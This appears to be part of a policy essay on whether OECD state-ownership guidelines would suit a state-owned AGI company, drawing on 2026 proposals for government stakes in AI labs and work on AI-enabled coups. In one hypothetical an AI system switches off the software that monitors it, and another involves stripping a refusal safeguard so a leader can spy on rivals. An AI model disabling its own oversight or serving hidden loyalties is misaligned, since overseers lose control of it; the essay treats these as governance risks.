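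Whether insulation makes a company safer therefore depends on whether the minister or the board cares more about safety, and on whether a regulator can enforce minimum safety standards on both. Researchers could study this with the method Baltrunaite and colleagues used to study profit, by comparing accidents and postponed maintenance before and after a board reform, both in the companies it covered and in similar ones it didn't.

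## Which forms of state involvement in an AGI project the Guidelines would cover

The Guidelines would apply to an AGI project only if a state owned or controlled it, so only then could their advice on insulating boards change how safely the project is run. In 2026 American politicians, officials and companies proposed several ways for the government to take part in AI companies, but the Guidelines would clearly cover few of these arrangements.

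### What people proposed in 2026

The American government took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 and had invested directly in at least ten companies by June 2026. On 4 June, NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reported that senior officials had held preliminary talks with major AI companies about taking shares in them too. The companies would give the shares voluntarily, and the returns could pay for something like a dividend to every household. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had first pitched the idea to President Trump in early 2025. Trump confirmed the talks on 5 June, according to Deutscher's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026).

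Mueller (2026), in *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*, reported on 17 June that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, which are federal investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund. Nobody had made a decision yet, and executives at Microsoft and Meta had been unenthusiastic about the idea.

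In July, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI might give the government 5% of the company and that it hoped other labs would give a similar share. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI's rival Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House.

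Senator Bernie Sanders wanted ten times as much, and on 18 June he introduced a bill to impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-person commission would manage the shares and use their votes to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate the commissioners from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. According to Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, the bill would apply to any company, not just AI labs, with over $200 million in gross receipts from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics.

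Full public ownership also has advocates, at least as a fallback. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) argued in August that the two companies might never make enough money to satisfy investors. If the companies fail, they propose that the government take them over and split each in two. The part that develops models would become a national laboratory under congressional oversight, and the data centres would operate like water or electricity utilities, with local or regional owners.

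In an interview published on 1 October, Trump said that he would not nationalise the leading labs. When asked why the government didn't take shares in them, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Evidently there was still no deal four months after the first reports.

### The OECD's tests

The OECD Guidelines' chapter on applicability and definitions limits their coverage to state-owned enterprises (SOEs). National law must recognise the organisation as an enterprise, and the state must own or control it. It must also pursue economic activities, such as selling a service in a market. Work done in the general interest, on a non-profit or cost-recovery basis, generally doesn't count as an economic activity.

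Ownership normally means a majority of the shares. Control means a majority of the votes, or another arrangement that gives the state an equivalent "decisive influence". The power to appoint most of the directors or the chief executive counts, as do veto rights if they are strong enough. The state can also control a company through a long-term right to use all or much of its assets and, in exceptional cases, through a contract. When the state holds a minority of the shares, or a golden share, whether the Guidelines cover the company depends on all the circumstances. If several state bodies act together, their holdings count together.

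The chapter also lists cases that normally fall outside the Guidelines:

- a body that does the work of general government, such as a central bank or a regulator
- a company that the state takes over for a limited and well-defined period because of insolvency
- a company that the state influences only through "bona fide regulation"
- a company that the state doesn't control and in which it holds shares only through asset managers or institutions such as pension funds

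Applied to the main forms that state involvement in an AGI project could take, the tests give roughly these answers.

| Arrangement | Do the Guidelines apply? | Reason | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small non-voting stake in a public fund | No | The state has neither a majority nor control | A side agreement that gives the state vetoes or the choice of chief executive |
| Majority stake, or power to appoint most directors | Yes | The state owns or controls the company | An insolvency takeover with a fixed end date |
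| Golden share | Depends on the facts | The powers attached to the share decide | A veto over foreign buyers is probably too narrow; a veto over every major decision probably isn't |
| Release controls or licensing | Normally no | Regulation isn't control | Officials use the rules to direct one company's business |
| Government agency or laboratory | Usually no | It isn't an enterprise, or it sells nothing | The law makes it a corporation that sells AI services |

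### Hard cases

Senator Sanders's bill would give the state exactly half of a company's shares and votes, just short of a majority. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones to the state as a tax, leaving the state with 100 out of 200. The tax applies to every class of share, so founders whose shares carry extra votes couldn't use them to outvote the state.

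Half of the votes is very close to control. No resolution that needs a majority could pass without the state. If the holders of a tenth of the private shares did not vote, the state would cast 50 of every 95 votes, or 53%, and could pass resolutions alone. In an earlier opinion piece, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, the senator asked for equal representation on each board, which would stop the state from choosing most of the directors. But he also wanted the state to be able to block harmful decisions, and a veto that broad would probably count as decisive influence.

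The Guidelines would therefore probably apply to the companies in the bill. The bill would violate the Guidelines, under which every director should have the same legal responsibilities. The state's directors would have to advance the commission's goals even against the company's financial interests, and shareholders couldn't hold them liable for it.

Golden shares are harder to classify. The Trump administration has one in U.S. Steel and has used it to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, according to the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets. This resembles the imaginary energy minister who wanted to save a loss-making power plant, except that the state doesn't need a majority of the shares. A steelmaker that needs permission to close plants can still decide most other things for itself, but a veto over large training runs and new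 releases would cover most of an AGI project's important decisions. The OECD's test would probably treat such a veto as control even if the state owned almost none of the project.

Under Schneier and Sanders's plan, Congress would fund a national laboratory that gives its models away. The Guidelines would not cover this laboratory. The plan's computing utilities would sell a service that private companies also sell, so the Guidelines would probably apply to them unless they only recovered their costs. If the Guidelines did apply, any cities or regions that owned the utilities should follow as many of the recommendations as fit.

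The same reasoning excludes a secret government laboratory that builds AGI for the armed forces, because it would sell nothing and defence is the work of general government. The state would have more power over such a project than over any company, yet the Guidelines would not even recommend arm's-length ownership. This makes some sense, because nobody expects a defence laboratory to be independent of the defence minister, and the legislature controls its budget directly. But such a laboratory would have no board that could refuse a dangerous order.

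The insolvency exception could also matter, since Schneier and Sanders imagine the government rescuing the companies as they fail. It wouldn't cover their plan, which is permanent, but it would cover a two-year rescue with a fixed end date. Schneier and Sanders note that a frontier model (one of the most capable) loses its value within months. A lab could therefore train several generations of models during such a rescue, and the government that controlled it would not be an owner under the Guidelines.

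### Influence without ownership

A government can thus gain great influence over an AGI project without triggering the Guidelines. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls this "soft nationalization" and argues that it is already happening in the United States. In its account, the labs stay private throughout. The government first demands information about models and computing clusters, then requires its consent for some releases, and later ties the labs into defence work and directs how their computing capacity is used.

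The second of these steps came in the summer of 2026, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts it. On 2 June an executive order called for a voluntary framework for frontier models and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it secret.

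The Center for American Progress is close to the Democrats and very critical of Trump, but commentators on the right read these events similarly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the order in June as an involuntary licensing regime in practice.

Whether this was "bona fide regulation" is debatable, since the OECD doesn't define the phrase. In favour, the government had a security reason, acted on particular models and didn't try to choose anyone's directors. It had also lifted the export controls on Anthropic by early July. On the other side, regulation normally has a legal basis and published rules. An analysis on the legal website Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have created mandatory licensing without existing statutory authority or a new law. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according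 to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent.)

On balance, these controls look like badly made regulation rather than a form of ownership, because delaying a product, even a company's most important one, leaves most decisions to the company. But the usual protections against bad regulation are weak here. A company can ask a court to overturn a refused licence, but OpenAI had agreed to a request. The chair of Australia Post was in a similar position when he told senators that he hadn't taken the prime minister's words as a direction. A lab that needs the government's goodwill for its next release also has a strong reason not to sue, although Anthropic and the Defense Department have been fighting in court over a separate matter.

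A government could also combine several kinds of influence that would not count as control on their own. It might hold a non-voting 5% stake in a lab, buy a large part of its output and decide when it can release models. Under the OECD's test, all the circumstances count, so the combination could amount to decisive influence. For example, if the armed forces reserved most of the lab's computing capacity for years, that might be a long-term right to use a substantial part of its assets.

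The Guidelines leave the government to apply the test itself, which is a problem because a government that benefits from informal influence has little reason to declare itself the owner. If it doesn't, it has no duty, even in principle, to publish what it expects of the lab or to record what its officials tell the lab's managers.

According to The Cairo Review, China's government steers private AI companies through party channels, data rules, procurement and the allocation of computing power, so it has less need to seize them. The OECD's definition of a state-owned enterprise includes control of a company's main decisions "through other means", which could cover some of this, though an outsider would find such control very hard to prove.

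### Customer, gatekeeper and possible shareholder

The American government had several roles towards the same few companies in 2026, most of which it took on within months. On 6 June, before the export controls added another role, Buntz (2026) described the combination in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*.

The government, as a customer, had been in dispute with Anthropic since early in the year. Anthropic would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department didn't want a supplier to set such limits. The department then moved to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The National Security Agency was using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to reports in early June. Within about two weeks, another part of the government had restricted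 the same model as a security danger.

Both judgements about Mythos could be right, because a tool that finds weaknesses is useful to a spy agency and dangerous if others use it. But Anthropic couldn't easily tell whether a demand came from a worried regulator or an annoyed customer.

Individual officials were even involved in both ownership and regulation. Lutnick had his own plan for the government's AI shares, and Trump also put him in charge of the export controls on Anthropic, as Mueller reports. Bessent favoured the rival plan for the shares and had given substantial input on the executive order about reviewing models. Guideline III.A advises against this mixture, though state ownership had not yet begun.

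OpenAI's offer shows why the mixture is a problem even if everyone behaves well. Reports of a 5% stake appeared on 2 July, while the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. News that GPT-5.6 could launch came six days later. There is no evidence that the two were connected, and Altman had been promoting the idea of a stake for over a year. But an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like an attempt to win favour. An official who cleared the model for good technical reasons would have had trouble proving that those were the reasons.

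Owning shares in a lab would give the government a direct financial interest in its own safety decisions. Suppose the lab is worth $1 trillion, roughly what some expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be worth when they went public. If a safety rule delays the lab's next model and cuts its value by 2%, a government that owns 5% of the shares loses $1 billion, and one that owns half loses $10 billion. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told NOTUS that a government in this position might become less willing to impose or enforce safety rules.

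Part of this problem would be solved if every lab gave up a similar share, as OpenAI hopes. If one lab's customers move to a rival during the delay, a government that owns 5% of both loses on one stake and gains on the other, so it has less reason to favour either lab. A rule that slows all the labs would still cost it money on every stake. The American Action Forum adds that a shareholder with a stake in every competitor may prefer that they compete less. The Sanders bill bars its commission from co-ordinating the companies' competitive conduct, but this ban would be hard to enforce when all the state's directors have the same instructions.

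### A passive stake or none at all

One response is to let the state share in the profits while keeping it out of the companies' decisions. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) proposes that a separate public fund hold any stake, and that no ministry that regulates, buys or uses AI run the fund. The shares would have capped or suspended voting rights. The state would either have no board seats or give them to independent people with a narrow financial mandate. It would have no special power over models' outputs, and the companies would get no protection from competition law, liability or safety rules.

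To keep the stake from turning into a bailout, Kalash also wants the state to promise not to rescue a failing lab or give it contracts to keep it in business. In return for public money or computing power, the state could ask the lab for warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price) or a share of revenue, and ask it to deposit its safety documentation with a third party.

A passive 5% state stake in a lab would fall outside the Guidelines but would follow much of their advice on separating roles. The Guidelines criticise passive owners of companies that have no other strong owner, but such a lab would have private shareholders to watch its managers, at least on financial matters.

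A fund with no votes can't press for lower prices or weaker rules, but the president who appoints the regulators can still want the fund to do well. In the October interview, Trump talked about the Intel stake mainly in terms of the money it had made. The design also gives up the influence that Senator Sanders wants the public to have, so safety would depend entirely on law and regulators. It would probably require legislation too. Axios thinks a deal with the labs would, and Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, quoted by Leddy, points out that the United States has no formal sovereign wealth fund and that an executive order can't create one.

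The R Street Institute rejects every form of state ownership of AI companies, including small stakes, and cites the OECD's work as evidence. It says that OECD reports have identified how SOEs "suffer from" politically motivated interference. But the Guidelines say that SOEs "may suffer" from it, and R Street leaves out the next sentence, which describes the opposite failure, a state that neglects its companies. The Guidelines also take no position on which activities belong in public ownership, so they can't show that a government should own no part of an AI company.

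R Street's concern about small stakes is more convincing when it draws on the case of U.S. Steel, where the government used a special right to impose a political choice on a company it didn't own. R Street fears that officials with similar rights over an AI company would use them to influence its models' output. This is a good argument against golden shares and Senator Sanders's voting shares, but a much weaker one against the non-voting stake that Kalash describes, which would carry no such right.

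R Street would rather have broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. These avoid the conflict that arises when the state is both owner and regulator, but they don't remove political pressure. R Street itself complains that the chairman of the federal broadcasting regulator has threatened television companies' licences because he disliked their coverage, and the government owns no shares in those companies.

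## Whether the model would work for an AGI project

Suppose a government owns every share of a company that builds the country's most capable AI systems and sells access to them. The company has no close domestic rival, and the armed forces buy a large part of its output. Because the company is state-owned and sells a service, the Guidelines apply, and the government tries to follow all of them.

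Whether a country should have only one such company is a separate question. Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, concludes in its note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that merging Western projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this is very uncertain. Forethought also thinks that the difference between a good and a bad single project matters more than the number of projects, so it matters which kind the OECD's advice would produce.

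### The parts of the model, one by one

Under Guideline III.A, the finance ministry, say, would own the company, a regulator would set the safety rules, and the defence ministry would handle purchasing. The OECD separates these roles mainly to keep competition fair, which matters less when the company has no competitors. For an AGI project, the better reason is that an owner who profits from a system shouldn't also decide whether it is safe to release.

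The separation works best if a customer without shares has limited power, which isn't true of the armed forces. Nick Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that the American government typically has no direct stake in companies such as Lockheed Martin, yet controls them more closely than most private firms. It is their main buyer, issues security clearances, stations its own staff at their plants and can make them put its orders first. If the armed forces bought 60% of the AGI company's output, a general might have more influence over the board than the finance minister. III.A also separates ministries only from each other. The head of government can usually dismiss all the ministers involved, and may be the person the public most needs protection from in an AGI project.

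The rules on boards would keep ministers and their deputies out, but qualified outsiders would be hard to find. Most people who understand how to train a frontier system have worked for the company, one of its suppliers or a rival it absorbed, and many own shares in the industry. Such ties can prevent a director from counting as independent under the 2024 definition. The government would have to accept directors who either can't follow the engineers' work or used to work with them.

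The Guidelines offer a partial solution. They require only an "appropriate number" of independent directors, and the OECD accepts that board committees may include outside experts who are not directors. The board could have an independent majority, a few specialists with declared ties, and a risk committee that brings in academics. The independent directors would still have to take much of the technical advice on trust. The OECD also advises against performance pay for directors, partly because it may encourage management to take excessive short-term risks. Avoiding such pay would matter more in an AGI project than in a railway, since a director with share options gains from a successful release and suffers very little of the harm from a disaster.

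Security clearances create a problem that the Guidelines don't address. Directors would probably need them to see the company's most important work, and the government normally grants them. It could block a candidate the nomination committee chose, or withdraw a sitting director's clearance so that she could no longer oversee that work, without using its power to remove her.

The limits on instructions depend on the owner being able to write down what it wants and then wait. Suppose the state's letter of expectations in January allows the company to release any system that passes a fixed set of tests. In April the company trains a system that can help design a pathogen, an ability the tests don't cover. The board may hold the system back, but the letter doesn't require it to. If the owner rewrites the letter every time a system has an ability it didn't expect, it will soon be managing the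 company through its letters, which the limits are meant to prevent.

Bostrom expects ordinary rule-making to fall behind if AI advances quickly. He compares this to a military campaign, where field commanders have to use their own judgement, so much depends on the values and competence of the people in key posts. He concludes that effective oversight may require unusually close ties between company and government, which is nearly the opposite of arm's-length ownership. These ties could include regular meetings with a task force of senior officials, or government representatives inside the company.

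A government could narrow the gap by making its expectations conditional. It could write in the letter that if a system can give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the company will not release it until the regulator agrees. This would also reduce the overlap between the ownership entity and the board over risk, because the state would set the limits on danger to the public and the board would decide how much financial risk to take. However, conditional rules only cover dangers that somebody anticipated.

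Chapter V's disclosure rules would work for the company's finances, directors' outside posts and executive pay. They are a poor fit for information about what an unreleased system can do or how to get around its safeguards, because publishing it would help thieves and foreign armies. The company could comply with Chapter V while citing confidentiality to withhold nearly everything that matters for safety.

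Secrecy can shut out legislators too. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. The closed hearings the OECD recommends would not have helped legislators who didn't know there was a project to ask about.

The lack of a comparable company would weaken benchmarking most. In such cases the OECD suggests comparing parts of the operation instead. The ownership entity could compare the company's data centre costs with those of cloud providers, but it couldn't tell whether six weeks of safety testing was enough for a system that nobody else has built. A rate-of-return target would be partly a guess, and a target set too high would push the board to release systems early.

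Rivals can provide scrutiny as well as figures for comparison. Forethought argues that competing projects have the expertise and motive to expose each other's malpractice, and may publish safety research to look more responsible. A company without rivals lacks its best-informed critics, and an ownership entity with a few dozen staff is a poor replacement for them.

### A private order from the prime minister

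Suppose the prime minister telephones the chief executive of the company, which has just finished a system far stronger than anything it sells. She wants her office to be the only user outside the company, and she wants a version without the safeguard that makes the system refuse to help spy on political opponents. She says national security requires secrecy, so he should tell nobody.

Leaders who want to take power illegally have always needed help from many people, such as soldiers and officials, and have failed when enough of them refused. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could do these people's work. They identify three main dangers: AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader, systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities. The prime minister's order would give her exclusive access, and removing the safeguard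 would make the system more obedient to her.

The call breaks several of the Guidelines. She has bypassed the chair and the ownership entity and is interfering in operations. Under IV.A.5, the state and the company should deal with each other on market terms, and under V.A.8 the company should disclose any material dealings.

Most of these rules concern how she asked. If she had instead gone through the finance ministry and paid a fair price, and the board had agreed and kept the contract confidential on security grounds, few of the Guidelines would clearly forbid the deal. Guideline VII.D.4 recommends action against using SOEs for political finance, patronage or personal enrichment, but a leader who wants to spy on her rivals might be doing none of these. A law against such surveillance would protect the public better here than the Guidelines.

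Several people could still refuse her or get in her way.

| Who | Why they could refuse | How the prime minister could get around them |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | The board, not the prime minister, decides whether he keeps his job | Promise him a better post, or have the board replaced |
| Board | It has operational autonomy, and each director is legally responsible | Replace the directors, or withdraw their clearances |
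| Engineers asked to remove the safeguard | The company should protect staff who report concerns to the board | Involve only two or three of them and invoke official secrecy |
| Finance minister, as owner | The order is not on the published list of permitted instructions | Dismiss him |
| Safety regulator | The law applies to the company whoever owns it | Keep the system secret from the regulator, or exempt government use |

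The chief executive matters most, because if he agrees to a request for access to unreleased systems, the others may never find out. Under the Guidelines, he can reasonably reply that the decision belongs to the board. That would be easier to say if the board had already adopted a written rule on who may use such systems.

The recommendation on record-keeping doesn't extend to the prime minister's office, so nobody has to record the call. An AI company has evidence that Australia Post lacked, because its computers can log who uses a system, when, and with which safeguards. An internal auditor who checked the logs could report directly to the board. But the Guidelines don't mention such logs, and a complicit administrator might be able to alter them.

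Even a formal written order would reach the public slowly. The prime minister could be using the system the night the order was issued, but if the deadline for publishing it were counted in parliament's sitting days, as Australia's is, a recess could delay publication for months.

If the chief executive and the board both refuse, the finance minister's next step is to replace the directors. Where the owner can remove them at will, she can sign a resolution the next morning, and a loyal board can appoint a new chief executive by the end of the week. Where the law requires good cause for removal and directors serve staggered four-year terms, she would need about two years to appoint a majority. She might try to remove them sooner by claiming that refusing to help with national security is good cause. A court could disagree, but perhaps only after the directors had left.

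In the worst case, then, the board's refusal delays her by a few days. The delay still helps, because the press and the opposition would ask why she had dismissed the whole board of the country's most important company, and she would lose the secrecy her plan depended on.

### A board that refuses to pause

Now take the opposite situation. The company is using a new system internally to help develop its successor. The safety regulator finds that the system has switched off some of the software that monitors it, and uses its legal power to order the company to stop running the system. The board refuses, arguing that the regulator's test was faulty, that a pause would cost €2 billion and let a foreign rival catch up, and that directors have a duty to act in the company's best interest.

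On paper, the Guidelines give a board operational autonomy from its owner but no right to break the law. Under III.E, the state should not exempt SOEs from laws and regulations, or from their enforcement, when they engage in economic activities. The board may challenge the order in court but, like a private company, may not ignore it.

The answer changes if someone other than the regulator gives the order. If the finance minister gives it as the owner, and pauses are not on the published list of instructions, he is interfering in operations and the board may refuse. A call from the prime minister would be as improper as her earlier one, even though this time she is right. The board could therefore properly refuse a wise order from the prime minister but would have to obey a foolish one from the regulator. That is reasonable where a competent regulator exists, but without one the government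 might have no proper way to stop the system quickly, since the Guidelines say so little about operational emergencies.

Enforcing the order is harder than settling who is right. A €100 million fine would mostly move public money around, because the state that collects it also owns the company that pays. Personal penalties for directors would work better. The owner could also dismiss them, and staggered terms wouldn't protect them, because defying a lawful safety order is clearly good cause for dismissal. But finding new directors takes time, and the system would keep running in the meantime. The regulator therefore needs a way to stop the system directly, such as the power to order the data centre's operator to shut it down.

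The board's suspicion might also be justified. Suppose the prime minister fails to get private access, then persuades the regulator to halt the company's work until the board gives in. Or suppose the regulator withdraws a system from everyone except the government, arguing that only the government can use it safely. The second order would look like a safety measure, but it would give her much of the private access she asked for.

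If the regulator orders a pause on a new system, the board should normally obey first and argue afterwards. Wrongly refusing could cause irreversible damage, which is worse than losing money to an unnecessary two-week pause. This reasoning is weaker for older systems that hospitals or power grids already depend on, because shutting them down could also kill people. The regulator should therefore be able to stop the new system without affecting the old ones.

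### Whether the model makes a power grab harder

Arm's-length ownership restores some of the obstacles that Davidson and his co-authors fear AI will remove. Before a leader can replace her soldiers and officials with AI, a chief executive and a board whom she can't simply command must agree to give it to her. If anyone refuses, she has to persuade or remove them, and each attempt makes it more likely that her plan will be exposed.

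The best argument for the model is that arm's-length ownership limits a project's integration with the government. The Forethought note supports this argument. Forethought expects a single project to become closely entangled with the government, partly because a president has limited time and can give more of it to one project than to several. Limiting this integration is one of the checks it suggests.

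Davidson and his co-authors worry that the leader of an AI project, as well as a head of government, could use it to seize power. A chief executive whom ministers may not instruct has more room to misuse the company's systems. Under the Guidelines, the board can dismiss him, and auditors report to the board. These safeguards would be little use against a system that someone has secretly trained to serve him while it appears to work normally. Forethought thinks secret loyalties would probably be easier to hide in a single project, because fewer outsiders would have the skill to find them.

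The first of three arguments against relying on the model is that the Guidelines bind nobody. After the report due in 2029, the working party has to report to the OECD Council only once every ten years (OECD, 2024). If a leader took over an AGI company in 2030, the next report might not appear until 2039. A government can make the rules binding by putting them into national law, as New Zealand and Ukraine have done with many of them.

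A law still depends on people who will enforce it. Forethought asks what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks and balances once it has enormous power. It also observes that competing companies restrain each other because they have to survive in the market, whereas a centralised project's checks would be a matter of policy and so easier for a government to drop. Courts can restrain a leader only while she has reason to fear them, and controlling the strongest AI might remove that reason.

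Third, the OECD designed its model for companies whose failures are mostly financial. A railway that loses a billion euros can get new directors and new capital. By contrast, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI then improved fast enough. Reports, evaluations and new directors all come after a mistake, which might be too late if an AGI project had already gained that much power. In the 2024 text, the OECD also wants boards to oversee the risks that a company creates through its operations and to prevent harm to others. But this adds to the board's duties without giving anyone outside the company a new way to stop the company.

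On balance, the model is worth having, but it isn't enough on its own. An insulated board could probably thwart a prime minister who wants secret access to the system and still hopes to win the next election, though not one who is ready to send police to the data centre. Denying secret access matters partly because a prime minister who had it for a few months might become willing to use force.

A government could also make exclusive access less valuable. Forethought suggests requiring a leading project to offer cheap access to systems nearly as good as its best. It also proposes that the project sell other developers the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of systems trained with about a tenth of the effective computing power of its strongest. The state could write such a duty into the company's public service obligations. If parliament, the courts and the press all had a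 system almost as strong as the prime minister's, hers would give her much less of an advantage. But criminals and hostile states would also find it easier to get strong systems.

### Central banks, weapons laboratories and wide share ownership

The Guidelines exclude central banks, but a government could copy central bank statutes for an AGI project instead. European Union treaties forbid the European Central Bank from taking instructions from any government. Members of its executive board serve a single term of eight years, and only the EU's Court of Justice can remove them early. The removal rule protects members much more than an undefined "good cause" standard would, and the single term means they don't have to please a government to be reappointed.

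Central banks can have this much independence partly because their main goal is narrow and the public can check the inflation rate every month. No similar figure exists for AI safety, so a board with the same independence would largely decide for itself what counts as success. Such a board would also be harder to overrule if it refused to pause the project.

Another model is that of the United States' nuclear weapons laboratories, such as Los Alamos, which the government owns but hires contractors to manage. The laboratories have combined outside management with secrecy for decades. By law, their directors assess the condition of the country's nuclear weapons every year, and their reports must reach the president unedited before going to Congress. An AGI company could use a similar channel for safety warnings. The weakness is that one department owns the laboratories, pays for most of their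 work and oversees much of their safety. A president who controlled that department would face fewer obstacles than the prime minister in the first case, and a contractor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to please the president.

Bostrom proposes to keep AGI companies private and open them to investors worldwide, under government regulation. He calls this a kind of dual veto, because both the company and the government would have significant power. His plan includes legal barriers to expropriation and data centres in several countries. In one version, a group of foreign governments would hold cryptographic keys, and the data centres would shut down if too many of them stopped sending approval.

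This plan goes further than the OECD's model in protecting a company from its own government. The prime minister would have to overcome private shareholders and foreign governments as well as a board. The host government could still lawfully block unsafe products and even halt development. But investors who had put in hundreds of billions would press the board to resist a halt, and promises not to interfere with their property would give them a legal argument against it.

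Share ownership is also very unequal. Bostrom replies that a project owned by the United States alone would be even more unequal, because it would exclude about 96% of the world's people. He estimates its Gini coefficient (0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything) at about 0.96, compared with perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership. That answers a complaint about fairness between countries, but within the host country, votes in proportion to wealth would be much less equal than one vote per citizen.

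Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) discusses a project owned jointly by several governments. Joint ownership would prevent any single leader from controlling the project. But the governments would first have to agree on how to run it, and the Guidelines offer only general advice on how several owners should co-ordinate.

### Changes the model would need

A government would have to add to the OECD's model to use it for an AGI company. Except where a source is named, the changes below are inferences from the two hard cases rather than existing proposals.

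Directors' terms should be entrenched in law, ideally as single, staggered terms of eight years. The law should also fix the number of seats, list the grounds for dismissal and require a court to confirm that one applies. Defying a lawful safety order should be one of those grounds and should lead to immediate suspension while the court decides. A body outside the prime minister's control should decide on directors' security clearances, since otherwise she could use them to get around these protections.

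A few legislators need clearances as well. The group should include members of the opposition, have its own technical staff and be told of any special access to an unreleased system within, say, two days. Bostrom comes close to this when he mentions congressional leaders as possible members of a task force that meets the company regularly. These legislators should also be free to tell the whole legislature that something is seriously wrong, without revealing the secret details, because otherwise they would know about a problem but couldn't alert their colleagues.

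The safety regulator should be separate from the owner, the armed forces and the prime minister's office. Guideline III.A already recommends part of this separation, but the regulator should also have a budget set by the legislature, salaries high enough to compete with the company for experts, and authority over every system the company runs, including those that only the government uses. The company should send the regulator a copy of its access logs as it creates them, so that nobody inside can rewrite them without being detected.

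The OECD wants governments to publish a list of the instructions that the owner may give. For an AGI company, this list should let the owner ask for more caution but never for less. The owner could tell the company to delay a release or test a system for longer, but no minister could tell it to give one office exclusive access, weaken a safeguard or hide a system from the regulator. The armed forces might need some versions with fewer safeguards, and the law could require the regulator's consent and notice to the cleared legislators for these versions. The company should record every request from anyone in government, including people with no role in ownership.

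The last addition is a legal power to order an emergency stop. The regulator could order the company to immediately stop training or running a particular system, and the board would have to comply before it could appeal. The order would lapse after two weeks unless a court extended it, which would make it a poor tool for punishing the company. It should bind every user, including the government, so that nobody could use a pause to gain exclusive access to the system.

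If a government could pass only one of these changes, the separate regulator would probably do the most good. It could discover the prime minister's secret access from the logs and could order the pause that the board in the second case refused.
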